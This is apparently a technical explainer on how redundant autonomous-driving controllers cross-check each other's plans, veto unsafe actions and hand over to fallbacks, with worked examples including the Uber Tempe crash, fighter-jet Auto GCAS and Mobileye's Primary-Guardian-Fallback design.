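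A network that maps camera images directly to steering may have no readable world model, so a learned check may be its only way to judge a peer's plan. Its peers can test its plan, but it can't test theirs without such a check, so it fills a column of the matrix but not a row. Engineers could train it to score a peer's plan directly, but an arbiter would then have to rely on a score that nobody can trace to an object on the road.

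Daruma can also raise a channel's score when that channel's world model matches those of its peers for several checks in a row, and designers can give more weight to the channel best suited to the conditions. Fu and colleagues warn that a channel that does poorly in many situations can make the whole car perform worse.

### What the records and simulations support

Cross-checking can help only if controllers make mistakes that their peers don't share. The California disengagement reports seldom give enough detail to tell what a second channel would have detected, so Fu and colleagues also watched 32 videos of road tests, just over ten hours of footage, with cars from nine companies. They compared the road with the picture on the car's display and found 71 scenes with a visible insufficiency. Of these, 62 could have led to a collision or another hazard if the driver had not stepped in or other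 road users had behaved differently. The companies had published some of the videos themselves and may have chosen favourable ones.

The team sorted the errors they saw into 16 types in four groups: world modelling, motion planning, following traffic rules, and recognising conditions such as the weather. World-model and planning errors were the most common in both the videos and the California reports. The matrix can address both kinds. A peer that detects an object the first controller missed can expose the danger, and a bad plan will fail in any accurate world model, including that of the controller that made it.

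The simulator runs with Apollo, Autoware.Auto and openpilot covered eleven scenes and revealed 42 insufficiencies, more than half of which were missed objects. Apollo and Autoware.Auto had 9 each and openpilot had 24. These counts do not rank the systems fairly, because only Apollo displayed predictions of what other road users would do. Wrong predictions could therefore be detected only in Apollo, and they account for 4 of its 9 insufficiencies.

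Apollo would still have been the best driver most of the time. Fu and colleagues picked out three cases in which it went wrong, and these have different implications for cross-checking.

- Apollo detected the crossing cyclist later than Autoware.Auto did. A check against Autoware.Auto's world model might have exposed the danger, but only if that model also predicted that the cyclist would cross.
- Apollo overestimated the size of a car in front, which could have made it brake or swerve for no reason. Autoware.Auto got the size right. In a matrix, however, Apollo's mistake would also count against any safe plan that passed close to that car.
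- Apollo predicted that an oncoming truck would cross the car's path, which could have caused needless emergency braking. Neither of the other systems displayed predictions, so the run does not show whether they would have done better.

The experiment did not test Daruma itself, because Fu and colleagues did not run the cross-channel analysis, the safety fusion or the arbiter in these scenes. They list an evaluation of the pattern as future work. A script drove the car, so the systems' plans could not affect the traffic or the next camera image. All eleven scenes took place on one map in clear weather, with every traffic light green. Apollo detected objects by lidar alone, and openpilot did not use its radar, so both may have missed more than they would on a real car.

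*The Safety Shell* ran a version of the full matrix in simulation, with cars that responded to its choices. Its four authors also worked on Daruma, so it is not independent support. They inserted errors and repeated each scene at speeds from 29 to 90 kilometres an hour. When the main channel missed an object or misplaced it, a car with only that channel crashed in every run, while a car with a second, unaffected channel and cross-checking never crashed. Apart from the inserted errors, all the world models predicted other road users' movements accurately, unlike the models in real cars.

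### Where the judgement goes wrong

The check fails if every controller misperceives the same hazard. In *The Safety Shell*, when both channels missed or misplaced the same object, the two-channel car crashed in every run, as did the car with no check. Adding a third channel that perceived the object correctly prevented every crash. When both channels perceived the hazard but planned badly, two channels were enough to prevent every crash, because either world model could expose the bad plans and trigger emergency braking. Shared perception errors are therefore more dangerous to this method than shared planning errors. According to the paper, there is no known way to measure how different two channels are, or how far their unknown weaknesses overlap.

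Controllers can also miss different things. In another scene, one channel missed a pedestrian in the lane and the other missed a car alongside. Each channel's preferred path was dangerous in the other's world model, so both plans failed even though the channels together had all the information they needed. The two-channel car braked hard, let the other car go by and then overtook the pedestrian.

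**Phantom objects** cause the opposite problem. If one controller detects a pedestrian who is not there, every plan that drives through the empty space is unsafe in its world model. A checker that can only order a stop then creates a hazard for the traffic behind. In *The Safety Shell*'s tests with a phantom pedestrian in the lane, such a checker braked at 8 metres per second squared, close to the limit of an ordinary car, and the car never reached its destination. With the two-channel version of the Safety Shell, the car always reached its destination with hardly any braking, because the channel that detects the phantom can plan a way round it, and that plan is safe in both world models.

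A machine can also ignore a warning that only one controller gives. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a car that switches to a fallback path only if it violates at least two safety constraints, each calculated from a different sensor channel. This prevents a false detection in one channel from stopping the car, but the car also won't stop for a real hazard that only one channel detects. Suppose three checkers make independent mistakes, and each misses 10 per cent of hazards and reports a nonexistent one in 1 per cent of safe scenes.

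| Rule for a veto | Hazards missed | Safe scenes vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one checker objects | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| At least two object | 2.8% | 0.03% |

Requiring two objections cuts false vetoes by a factor of 100, but it lets through 28 times as many hazards. It would also have accepted A's and B's plans to drive on in the example with the pedestrian. *The Safety Shell*, in its survey of earlier designs, describes another approach, which lets the main planner use only the space that both channels classify as free. The planner then avoids phantoms from the start, but it also drives more cautiously.

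Melliar-Smith noted that a log of rejected results will reveal when a test rejects good results, but not when it accepts bad ones. An engineer who adjusts a checker using only its log of vetoes will therefore see many reasons to relax it and few to tighten it.

A plan may be safe only if the controller that proposed it stays in control. Suppose a controller pulls into the oncoming lane to overtake a cyclist. The manoeuvre takes 5 seconds and a lorry will arrive in 7, so completing it leaves 2 seconds to spare. After 3 seconds, the arbiter hands over to a peer that instead drops back behind the cyclist, which takes another 5 seconds. The car is now in the oncoming lane until second 8, one second after the lorry arrives. Switching between the plans was unsafe, even though each might have been reasonable if followed from the start. A check that looks only 3 seconds ahead might not show the lorry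 as a danger.

The check should therefore cover what happens if the car abandons the plan partway through. *The Safety Shell* covers one such case by testing paths on which the car follows the plan up to a given moment and then brakes as hard as possible. It uses the result to decide how long an intervention can wait. However, emergency braking does not always avoid the danger, because a car that stops in the oncoming lane is still in the lorry's way.

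Controllers can also **have different limits on acceptable risk**, even when they agree about everything on the road. One may allow a car to pass a cyclist with a metre to spare, while another requires a metre and a half. Better sensors will not remove this difference. In the pedestrian example, the stop has a highest risk of 0.08, so it meets a limit of 0.25, but no plan meets a limit of 0.05. The limit cannot be zero, because a car can rule out every accident only by staying off the road.

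*The Safety Shell* avoids part of the problem by applying one formula and one limit to every world model. The limit, 0.25, reflects the experimenter's own sense of what felt unreasonably risky and, according to the paper, needs refining. If each controller used its own learned scoring instead, a score of 0.2 might mean different things from different controllers, and taking the highest score would let the controller most prone to overstating risk decide.

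Engineers can instead agree on explicit rules in advance. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of such rules, prescribes minimum distances based on the vehicles' speeds and assumptions about how hard they can brake or accelerate. It guarantees safety if every vehicle follows the rules, which human drivers are unlikely to do. *The Safety Shell* also argues that some complex situations call for responses that simple distance rules do not allow.

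## How a veto stops a dangerous action in time

A veto has to block a dangerous plan while a safe fallback is still available. If a car is heading for a stopped lorry, a veto at 80 metres leaves enough room to brake firmly, but at 20 metres the car will crash anyway. A checker therefore has to judge both whether the plan looks dangerous and whether the fallback would still work after the next action.

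### States the fallback can still save

The safe set contains actions, but a veto also needs a set of states. A state is everything that matters at one moment, such as the car's position and speed and the positions of other road users. A state can break no rule and still leave no way to avoid breaking one later. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so its state is still allowed, but no braking can prevent the collision.

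The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) defines it using states where the machine can safely remain forever, such as hovering for a drone or standing upright for a walking robot. A state is recoverable if the fallback can bring the machine to one of these states within a fixed number of steps, without leaving the allowed states on the way.

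The set of states the veto allows depends on the fallback, because one that can brake and swerve can keep the car safe in more states than one that can only brake. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes an ideal veto, which uses the largest set of states that any control could keep safe and blocks an action only if it would take the car out of that set. Real fallbacks are simpler, so real vetoes also block some actions after which better driving could have kept the car safe.

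Let R be the recoverable set, and let F(x, u) contain every state that might follow if the machine takes action u in state x. There may be many, because road grip and other people's movements are uncertain. The veto follows one rule:

allow u only if F(x, u) ⊆ R; otherwise use the fallback

A proof by induction shows that this keeps the machine safe. Suppose the machine is in R at some step. If the veto allows the proposed action, every possible next state is in R, because the rule requires it. If the veto blocks the action, the fallback takes its first step along a route that leads safely to rest. The remainder of the route still leads there, so the new state is also in R. A machine that starts in R therefore stays in R, which contains no forbidden states.

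The proof makes no assumption about the controller that proposed the action, so the guarantee holds even if that controller is a badly trained neural network or changed overnight. But the proof assumes that F includes what actually happens, that the checker has the correct current state, and that the fallback works when needed. Bastani assumes known physics and accurate perception. If the checker's world model omits a pedestrian, the proof doesn't rule out hitting her. If the road is icier than the model allows, the checker may classify a state as recoverable when it isn't.

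Engineers can widen F to cover worse conditions, but this leads to more vetoes. They can also accept a probability of recovery instead of a guarantee. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes a method that learns from data how the machine moves, and counts a state as recoverable if the fallback is likely enough to succeed from there. But even a one-in-a-million risk at each decision could add up to 3.6 per cent in an hour at ten decisions a second.

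### How long the veto can wait

For a car whose fallback is braking in its lane, the edge of the recoverable set is a distance. At speed v, with a delay δ before the brakes act and a deceleration b, the car needs

stopping distance = v × δ + v² ÷ (2b)

At 20 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², the car travels 6 metres before the brakes act and 33 while slowing, about 39 in all. If a stationary obstacle is 80 metres ahead, the car has 41 metres to spare, so the veto must act within about 2 seconds. Until then, the controller in charge may detect the obstacle and correct its own plan.

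| Speed (m/s) | Braking (m/s²) | Delay (s) | Stopping distance (m) | Time left at 80 m (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 0.3 | 39 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 6 | 0.8 | 49 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.3 | 73 | 0.4 |
| 25 | 6 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 6 | 0.3 | 84 | None |

An extra half-second of delay shortens the time a checker can wait before vetoing by half a second, but halving the grip shortens it by more than three times as much. A checker that assumes a dry road in the rain may therefore veto too late.

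The delay covers the whole chain from sensor to brakes. A lidar that scans ten times a second can add a tenth of a second before the check starts. Requiring the danger to appear in three scans in a row removes many false alarms but adds another 0.2 seconds, or 4 metres at this speed.

Waiting until the last moment also means braking as hard as the fallback can. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) describes a gentler method that tracks the stopping margin, the room that would be left if the car began braking now. When the margin falls below a threshold, the system mixes some braking into the learned controller's command. Raising the threshold or strengthening the mix never makes the car travel farther before stopping, so engineers can adjust its caution by changing either setting alone.

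### Simplex: switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, lets engineers try out a new controller on a critical machine without having to trust it. It pairs a high-performance controller with a simple safe one and works in a loop:

1. The high-performance controller computes a command.
2. A monitor checks whether the machine is in a state from which the safe controller can recover.
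3. If it is, the command goes through. If not, the safe controller takes over.
4. The monitor returns control once the machine is well inside the recoverable set.

In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) built this loop for two real machines, with a neural network as the high-performance controller. They ran the network and the safety programs on one chip but in separate virtual machines, so that a crash or cyberattack on the network's side would not reach the monitor.

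The first machine was a pendulum. A motor swings a horizontal arm, and a pole that pivots freely at the end of the arm has to stay upright. Its state x consists of two angles and two speeds. The team approximated the recoverable set by an ellipsoid, the four-dimensional counterpart of an oval, and turned it into a single number:

instability index = xᵀPx

The matrix P sets how much each angle and speed counts toward the index, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The safe controller took over when the index reached 1 and kept control until the index fell below 0.1. The gap between these two thresholds prevents rapid switching.

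In an invented version with one angle and one speed, the index could be (angle ÷ 10°)² + (speed ÷ 50°/s)². At 6° and 30°/s, the index is 0.72 and the network keeps control. At 8° and 40°/s, it is 1.28, so the safe controller takes over. At 2° and 10°/s, it is 0.08, and the network gets control back.

The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds and the control program every 4. When the team gave the pendulum a strong push, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the safe controller, which brought the pole back near balance, and the network then resumed control. In 10,000 measurements, sending the state to the network and getting a command back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The slowest case only just met the 4-millisecond deadline, but the monitor could also switch controllers if the network's command was late.

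The induction proof requires a test of the pendulum's next state, but this monitor tests only the current one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that one bad command could move the pendulum from inside the ellipsoid to a state from which it could not recover. They skipped the prediction because computing time was short and the ellipsoid was a conservative estimate, and the problem never arose in their experiments. They also sampled the ellipsoid's edge in simulation, varying the pendulum's physical properties by 5 per cent, and found no unrecoverable state, though sampling cannot prove that none exists.

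The second machine was a small rover that drove itself along a corridor about 20 metres long, with two turns. The team defined three zones by the distance to the nearest obstacle, measured by lidar, instead of calculating a recoverable set. The safe controller limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second in the outermost zone and 1 metre per second in the next, and stopped the rover in the innermost. A person then had to approve the restart. The wheels slipped on the smooth floor, so the team set the speed limits by experiment.

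The rover stopped in time when the team sent it towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, it began to stop within one lidar cycle, a tenth of a second. They then imitated an attacker by doubling the network's speed commands, to as much as 2 metres per second. The rover weaved and came close to the walls, and the zones slowed it several times, but it reached the end without a safety stop.

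One successful run at doubled speed does not show that the side zones are wide enough at 2 metres per second. The team had made these zones narrow to avoid constant false stops in a corridor only about 2 metres wide. They reasoned that this was enough because the network never commanded more than 1 metre per second, but that was no longer true once they doubled its commands.

Cars are a harder case, because a safe controller that can handle every road situation is itself a complete driving system. Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic Redundancy*, wrote that nobody had yet built one without essentially duplicating the existing driving software. Their safety layer covers only missed obstacles. It uses a verifiable lidar algorithm that only has to detect whether something is there, not identify it as a pedestrian or a van. If the main software misses an obstacle that puts the car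 at risk, the safety layer overrides that software.

### Shields: working out the vetoes in advance

A shield is a veto that engineers compute before the machine runs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) treat control as a game between the controller and its surroundings. The surroundings may make any move that a rough model allows, and the controller wins if it never breaks a safety rule. The computation starts with the set of all states that obey the rules. It removes every state where no available action is certain to keep the machine inside the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield allows only actions that are certain to stay inside it.

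One example is a tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. After the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states, and the resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

The figure of 93 comes from working backwards. The level must not reach 100 litres, and in the worst case it rises by 2 litres a second. So 98 litres is already too much with one compulsory second left, 96 is too much with two, and 94 is too much with all three. A rule that only looked at the current level would allow the valve to open at 97 litres, and the tank could overflow before the valve was allowed to close again.

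Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as its model permits, because it blocks an action only if some behaviour in the model could force a violation afterwards. The shield can either let the controller choose from a list of safe actions or correct the controller's choice. The controller can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

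This method becomes impractical as the number of states grows. A road scene with just six measurements, each with 100 possible values, has a trillion states. Bastani avoids the problem with model predictive shielding, which checks only the state the machine is about to enter. The program simulates one step of the proposed action, then simulates the fallback for up to N steps. If the fallback reaches a resting state safely, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

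Bastani tested the veto on a simulated cart that had to move to the right while balancing a pole. The controller had trained on runs of 200 steps. On runs of 1,000 steps, it almost always ended up in unsafe states without the veto, but stayed safe throughout with the veto. The check used the correct equations of motion, which are not available for a real machine.

Such a check can also veto needlessly, because it only tests whether switching to the fallback almost immediately would be safe. In the overtaking example, a car beside a cyclist may no longer have time to drop back, though it could still finish the pass and then brake in its own lane. A method called gatekeeper looks for a later moment when switching to the fallback would be safe. If there is one, and the journey up to it is also safe, gatekeeper lets the controller continue.

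*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods in simulation. In one test, a robot had to get down a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback was to hide in a side pocket. With model predictive shielding, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal, and its main controller was in charge 55 per cent of the time. With gatekeeper, the robot hid once and then reached the goal, and its main controller was in charge 88 per cent of the time. In a motorway test, the main controller was in charge 68 per cent of the time with model predictive shielding and 100 per cent with gatekeeper. Each percentage is an average of only five runs.

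The extra freedom limits when a machine with several controllers can safely switch between them. If gatekeeper has approved an overtake because the car can brake after completing it, the car has to complete it. Handing over to another controller that would drop back would invalidate the check. The prediction also has to cover a longer period, during which other drivers may do something unexpected.

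### Barrier functions: changing the action slightly

Simplex replaces the whole command, whereas a control barrier function lets the machine change the command only as much as safety requires. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) applies the method to cruise control and lane keeping.

Engineers choose a function h of the state that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. The machine may approach the edge, but only at a rate that shrinks as h does:

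rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The constant α sets how quickly the machine may use up its margin. A small optimisation program picks, from the commands that satisfy this condition, the one closest to what the controller proposed.

For the braking car, let h be the distance d to the obstacle minus the braking distance, ignoring the delay:

h = d − v² ÷ (2b)

With acceleration a, the distance shrinks at a rate of v, and the braking distance changes at a rate of v × a ÷ b. Putting these into the condition gives a limit on acceleration:

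a ≤ −b + α × b × h ÷ v

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second with b = 6 and α = 0.5, and the controller proposes to hold that speed, so a = 0.

| Distance (m) | h (m) | Highest allowed a (m/s²) | Command sent (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 46.7 | +1.0 | 0 |
| 50 | 16.7 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| 33.3 | 0 | −6.0 | −6.0 |

At 80 metres the proposal passes unchanged. At 50 metres the car has to brake at 3.5 m/s². A switch at the edge of the recoverable set would instead do nothing until 33.3 metres and then brake fully.

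Finding a suitable h is the hard part. Distance alone is not enough, because braking does not immediately change how fast the gap is closing. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) explains that a function cannot serve as a barrier function if its rate of change does not depend on the command. The program may also find no command that satisfies every condition, so the machine still needs a fallback.

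Small corrections suit some disagreements between controllers better than others. If the obstacle is in the middle of the lane and a controller proposes an offset of 1.2 metres, moving it to the nearest safe offset, 1.5 metres, is a sensible correction. But a proposal of +0.1 would become +1.5 and one of −0.1 would become −1.5, so a tiny change in the proposal can send the car round the other side of the obstacle.

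### How many checkers must object

A machine with several checkers needs a rule for when their objections block an action. Suppose that three checkers make independent mistakes, and each misses 1 per cent of dangerous actions and objects to 0.01 per cent of safe ones. If any one of them may veto, a danger gets through only when all three miss it:

missed = 0.01³ = 10⁻⁶

false = 1 − 0.9999³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁴

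If two must agree, a danger gets through when at least two miss it:

missed = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁴

false ≈ 3 × 0.0001² = 3 × 10⁻⁸

These fractions are easier to judge as driving time. Suppose the checkers test ten actions a second and a controller proposes a dangerous action once every 100 hours.

| Rule | Average time between missed dangers | Average time between false vetoes |
|---|---|---|
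| Any one may veto | 100 million hours | 6 minutes |
| Two must agree | 340,000 hours | 930 hours |

In practice, false alarms tend to last for several checks in a row, so they would come in fewer, longer episodes. Even so, by these figures, letting any one checker veto an action adds about 3.6 million false vetoes for each additional danger it stops.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the car does after a veto. If it switches to a peer's plan that every checker accepts, passengers may hardly notice. If it makes an emergency stop every six minutes, it is unusable, and the stops will cause crashes. The car can also respond in stages, easing off the accelerator when one checker vetoes a plan and braking hard when two do.

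As with recovery blocks, shared mistakes limit how low the share of missed dangers can go. If one danger in a thousand gets past all three checkers, the share missed when any one may veto rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand. When two must agree, it rises to about 1.3 in a thousand, so letting any one checker veto loses most of its advantage.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

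A veto replaces one action with another, and the replacement can be worse. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) warn in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* that simply stopping can be very risky in the fast lane of a motorway or in a tunnel.

Suppose two cars are travelling in the fast lane at 30 metres per second, one 30 metres behind the other. A false veto makes the first car brake at 6 m/s², although nothing is in its way. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. By the time the second car starts braking, the first is 9 metres per second slower, and the gap keeps closing at that rate. The second car hits the first about 4 seconds after the veto.

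In terms of the recoverable set, a car stopped in the fast lane is not in a resting state, because it cannot safely stay there. The hard shoulder is a better place to stop, but to change lanes and reach it, the fallback has to detect the cars alongside and predict their movements. If the next lane is full, the fallback may have to keep driving for a while. Törngren and colleagues therefore want the safety channel to have its own sensors and a choice of manoeuvres, including an emergency stop and pulling over.

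A fallback with these abilities begins to resemble a full driving system, which is one reason to use a peer's plan as the alternative when it passes the checks. The machine also needs rules for when to hand control back. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning machines, lists such rules among the requirements for safe switching, along with enough lead time to cover the delays.

### A veto that came too late

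On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the driving software first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour (19.7 metres per second). The software then switched repeatedly between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it switched, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting where she would go.

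With the braking and delay of the earlier example, a car at that speed needs about 38 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 1.9 seconds without braking. The software detected the imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, which by that estimate was too late to stop but early enough to slow down before hitting her. It did not brake even then, because Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking to give the software time to confirm the danger or the human operator time to take over. The pause ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking at a phone and braked only after the crash.

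Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had also fitted automatic emergency braking, a separate system that could have intervened. Uber's installation switched it off whenever Uber's own software was driving, so it could not veto that software's actions.

### A veto that works in fighter aircraft

Fighter aircraft have a much better record with an automatic veto. Pilots sometimes lose consciousness or their sense of direction and fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in 2014. When a collision with the ground is imminent, the system takes over from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

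Hobbs and colleagues describe how an automatic system saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Warnings sounded in the cockpit and the instructor shouted "recover" three times over the radio, but the unconscious student could not respond. The system took over around the third call, and the aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

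The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and estimates that it can prevent 98 per cent of crashes into the ground. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved in its *Auto GCAS*. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* (2026) reports that the system also saved three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020.

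The designers also had to guard against false vetoes, because a sudden pull-up can ruin a low-level mission or put the aircraft in the path of another. One of the requirements Air Combat Command lists is that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. A count of saves does not show how often the system takes over needlessly.

The task is also simpler than a car's because the ground does not move and the air above is usually empty, so the same manoeuvre works in most places. A car's fallback has to find a gap among moving vehicles, whose drivers may react to the manoeuvre.

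## How the system chooses which controller acts

After the checks, the arbiter may have several safe plans, one or none. Most designs put one controller in charge by default and replace it only when a check blocks its plan, so the arbiter needs little more than a fixed order of priority and the check results. If the arbiter instead rescored every plan ten times a second and took the best, two nearly equal plans could make the car switch back and forth between them.

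The table lists the main designs. A stored stop is a stopping manoeuvre that the car has prepared in advance.

| Design | Who proposes | Who may block | If no proposal passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Three channels | A voter, when no two outputs are similar | Stored stop |
| Kopetz's doer, checker and fallback | A primary and a fallback | One monitor, which checks both | Stored stop |
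| Layered doer, checker and fallback | A primary and a fallback | A separate checker for each | Stored stop |
| AD-EYE | A main channel and a fallback | A supervisor, which checks only the main channel | The fallback drives unchecked, or a stored stop if it is silent |
| Two controllers checking each other | Both | Each may block the other | Emergency stop |
| Primary-Guardian-Fallback | The Primary and the Fallback | The Guardian, which checks only the Primary | The Fallback drives unchecked |
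| Safety Shell | Every channel | Any channel's world model | Emergency braking at the last safe moment |

### A driver, a checker and a backup

TrustMotion's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes a four-part design proposed by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz. A primary system drives, and a fallback system produces its own commands at the same time. A monitor tests the output of both. A small decision system forwards the primary's commands if the monitor approves them, and otherwise forwards the fallback's.

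The monitor also checks that the primary sends the same plan to it and to the decision system. According to Drago and colleagues, the decision system returns a copy of the plan it received, so the monitor can compare the two. There are two identical decision systems in case one breaks. If the fallback breaks, the primary brings the car to a stop while it still can.

A dangerous plan from the primary reaches the wheels only if the monitor wrongly approves it, so two parts have to fail. But if the monitor goes silent, neither plan has approval and the car makes its stored stop. The design therefore ends the journey after a single failure so that the car doesn't drive without a check.

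In TrustMotion, Wilfried Steiner of the safety-technology company TTTech sets a target of at most one failure in 100 million hours of driving, and points out that individual computers and programs fail far more often. He reports that his team simulated all possible failure scenarios and found Kopetz's architecture safe. Such a simulation tests the selection logic but cannot show how often a real monitor would approve a dangerous plan.

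In the layered version, the primary and the fallback each have a checker. If the fallback or its checker breaks, the primary layer keeps driving. If the primary or its checker breaks, the fallback layer stops the car. This version completes more journeys than Kopetz's, but the car may drive for a long time with no working backup.

AD-EYE, a research design, splits its second channel into two parts. One part uses simplified perception to set limits on the main channel. If the main channel breaks those limits, the other part takes over and follows a previously validated path to a stop. Nothing checks that fallback plan, so an error in it can go unnoticed until the car uses it.

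An industry working group compared designs for cars that let the driver look away from the road. Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024) reports that the most suitable designs all combined a doer, a checker and a fallback. The group found it hard to make these parts sufficiently independent in real hardware and software.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes a similar structure in BMW's Personal Pilot L3. The main planner, called the comfort channel, already accounts for safety limits based on all the sensors combined. As a second line of defence, the system switches to a fallback path, but only when at least two sensor channels show violations. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines voting with a fallback inside the perception system, where a voter compares learned models and a simpler path without AI serves as the fallback.

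A simple rule for choosing between controllers can prevent many crashes. *SafetyNet* (2021) describes a learned planner with a layer that substitutes a fallback path when the learned one fails a check, for example because it leaves the road or would hit another vehicle. In simulation, the layer reduced collisions by 95 per cent, close calls by 40 per cent and uncomfortable braking by 92 per cent, but it increased cases of passive behaviour by 29.5 per cent.

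A machine can have more than one fallback. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), a simulated car that rejects all its new plans first tries to continue its last one. This often works for a brief failure, because each plan covers several seconds. If the old plan is no longer safe, the car tries a path that it prepared for emergencies. If that fails too, it makes an emergency stop, which needs no approval because no other option remains.

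### Two controllers that check each other

Two complete driving controllers can check each other's plans without a separate checker. The arbiter follows controller A's plan if B accepts it. If B vetoes it, the arbiter follows B's plan if A accepts that one. If each vetoes the other's plan, the car stops.

Suppose B breaks and its plans and verdicts become arbitrary, while A still works. If B accepts A's safe plan, the car follows that plan. If B vetoes A's plan, the car can follow B's plan only if A accepts it, and otherwise it stops. A single broken controller therefore cannot cause a dangerous action, as long as stopping is safe.

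A broken controller can keep the car from moving by vetoing every plan and proposing none that the other controller accepts. The arbiter cannot resolve this standoff because it receives the same two vetoes whichever controller is broken. A mutual veto also does not prove that either controller is broken, since each may have detected a real hazard that the other missed. A third system can resolve the standoff without having to produce the same plan as either controller.

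### Primary, Guardian and Fallback

Mobileye uses three systems in this way and calls the design Primary-Guardian-Fallback. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, by its chief executive, Shashua, and chief technology officer, Shalev-Schwartz, gives the example of finding the car's lane. Three systems may draw three slightly different lanes, so there is no majority. Instead, the Primary and the Fallback each predict where the lane is, and the Guardian only judges whether the Primary's prediction is valid. If it is, the car uses that prediction. Otherwise, it uses the Fallback's.

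Let each system fail with probability ε, independently of the others. For the Guardian, failing means accepting an invalid answer or rejecting a valid one. There are eight possible cases:

| Primary | Guardian | Fallback | Answer used | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Accepts (right) | Valid | Primary's, valid | (1 − ε)³ |
| Valid | Accepts (right) | Invalid | Primary's, valid | ε(1 − ε)² |
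| Valid | Rejects (wrong) | Valid | Fallback's, valid | ε(1 − ε)² |
| Invalid | Rejects (right) | Valid | Fallback's, valid | ε(1 − ε)² |
| Valid | Rejects (wrong) | Invalid | Fallback's, invalid | ε²(1 − ε) |
| Invalid | Rejects (right) | Invalid | Fallback's, invalid | ε²(1 − ε) |
| Invalid | Accepts (wrong) | Valid | Primary's, invalid | ε²(1 − ε) |
| Invalid | Accepts (wrong) | Invalid | Primary's, invalid | ε³ |

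The car gets a valid answer in the first row, where nothing fails, and in the next three, where one system fails. It gets an invalid answer whenever two or more fail. Adding the last four rows gives

system error = 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³ ≈ 3ε²

If each system fails once in 1,000 decisions, the combination fails about three times in a million.

On a yes-or-no question, the Primary-Guardian-Fallback rule gives the same answer as a majority vote among the three systems. The two rules therefore have the same error, since both go wrong when at least two of the systems do. Mobileye's example is whether to brake, with the camera as Primary, radar as Guardian and lidar as Fallback. The car does what the camera and radar indicate if they agree, and otherwise follows the lidar. Because the lidar must then agree with one of them, the car always follows the majority.

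A simpler rule would be to brake whenever any sensor indicates a need to, but this would make unnecessary braking three times as likely, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*.

The Guardian suits controllers that can differ safely, because the Fallback's own answer has no influence on the verdict.

Using one ε for all three systems hides a choice that engineers have to make about the Guardian. Let p and f be the chances that the Primary and the Fallback are wrong, m the chance of a missed veto, and v the chance of a false one. For small values, the formula becomes

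system error ≈ p × m + p × f + v × f

False vetoes matter because they hand control to the Fallback, which may be the weaker driver. Suppose p, m and v are each 1 in 1,000, but f is 10 in 1,000. The system error is then about 21 in a million. A more cautious Guardian that rejects 10 valid plans in 1,000 raises the error to about 111 in a million. Even if that Guardian never missed a danger, the error would still be about 110 in a million.

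The formulas also hold only if mistakes are independent. If the Primary and the Guardian both fail to detect the same pedestrian, the dangerous plan goes ahead, however good the Fallback is.

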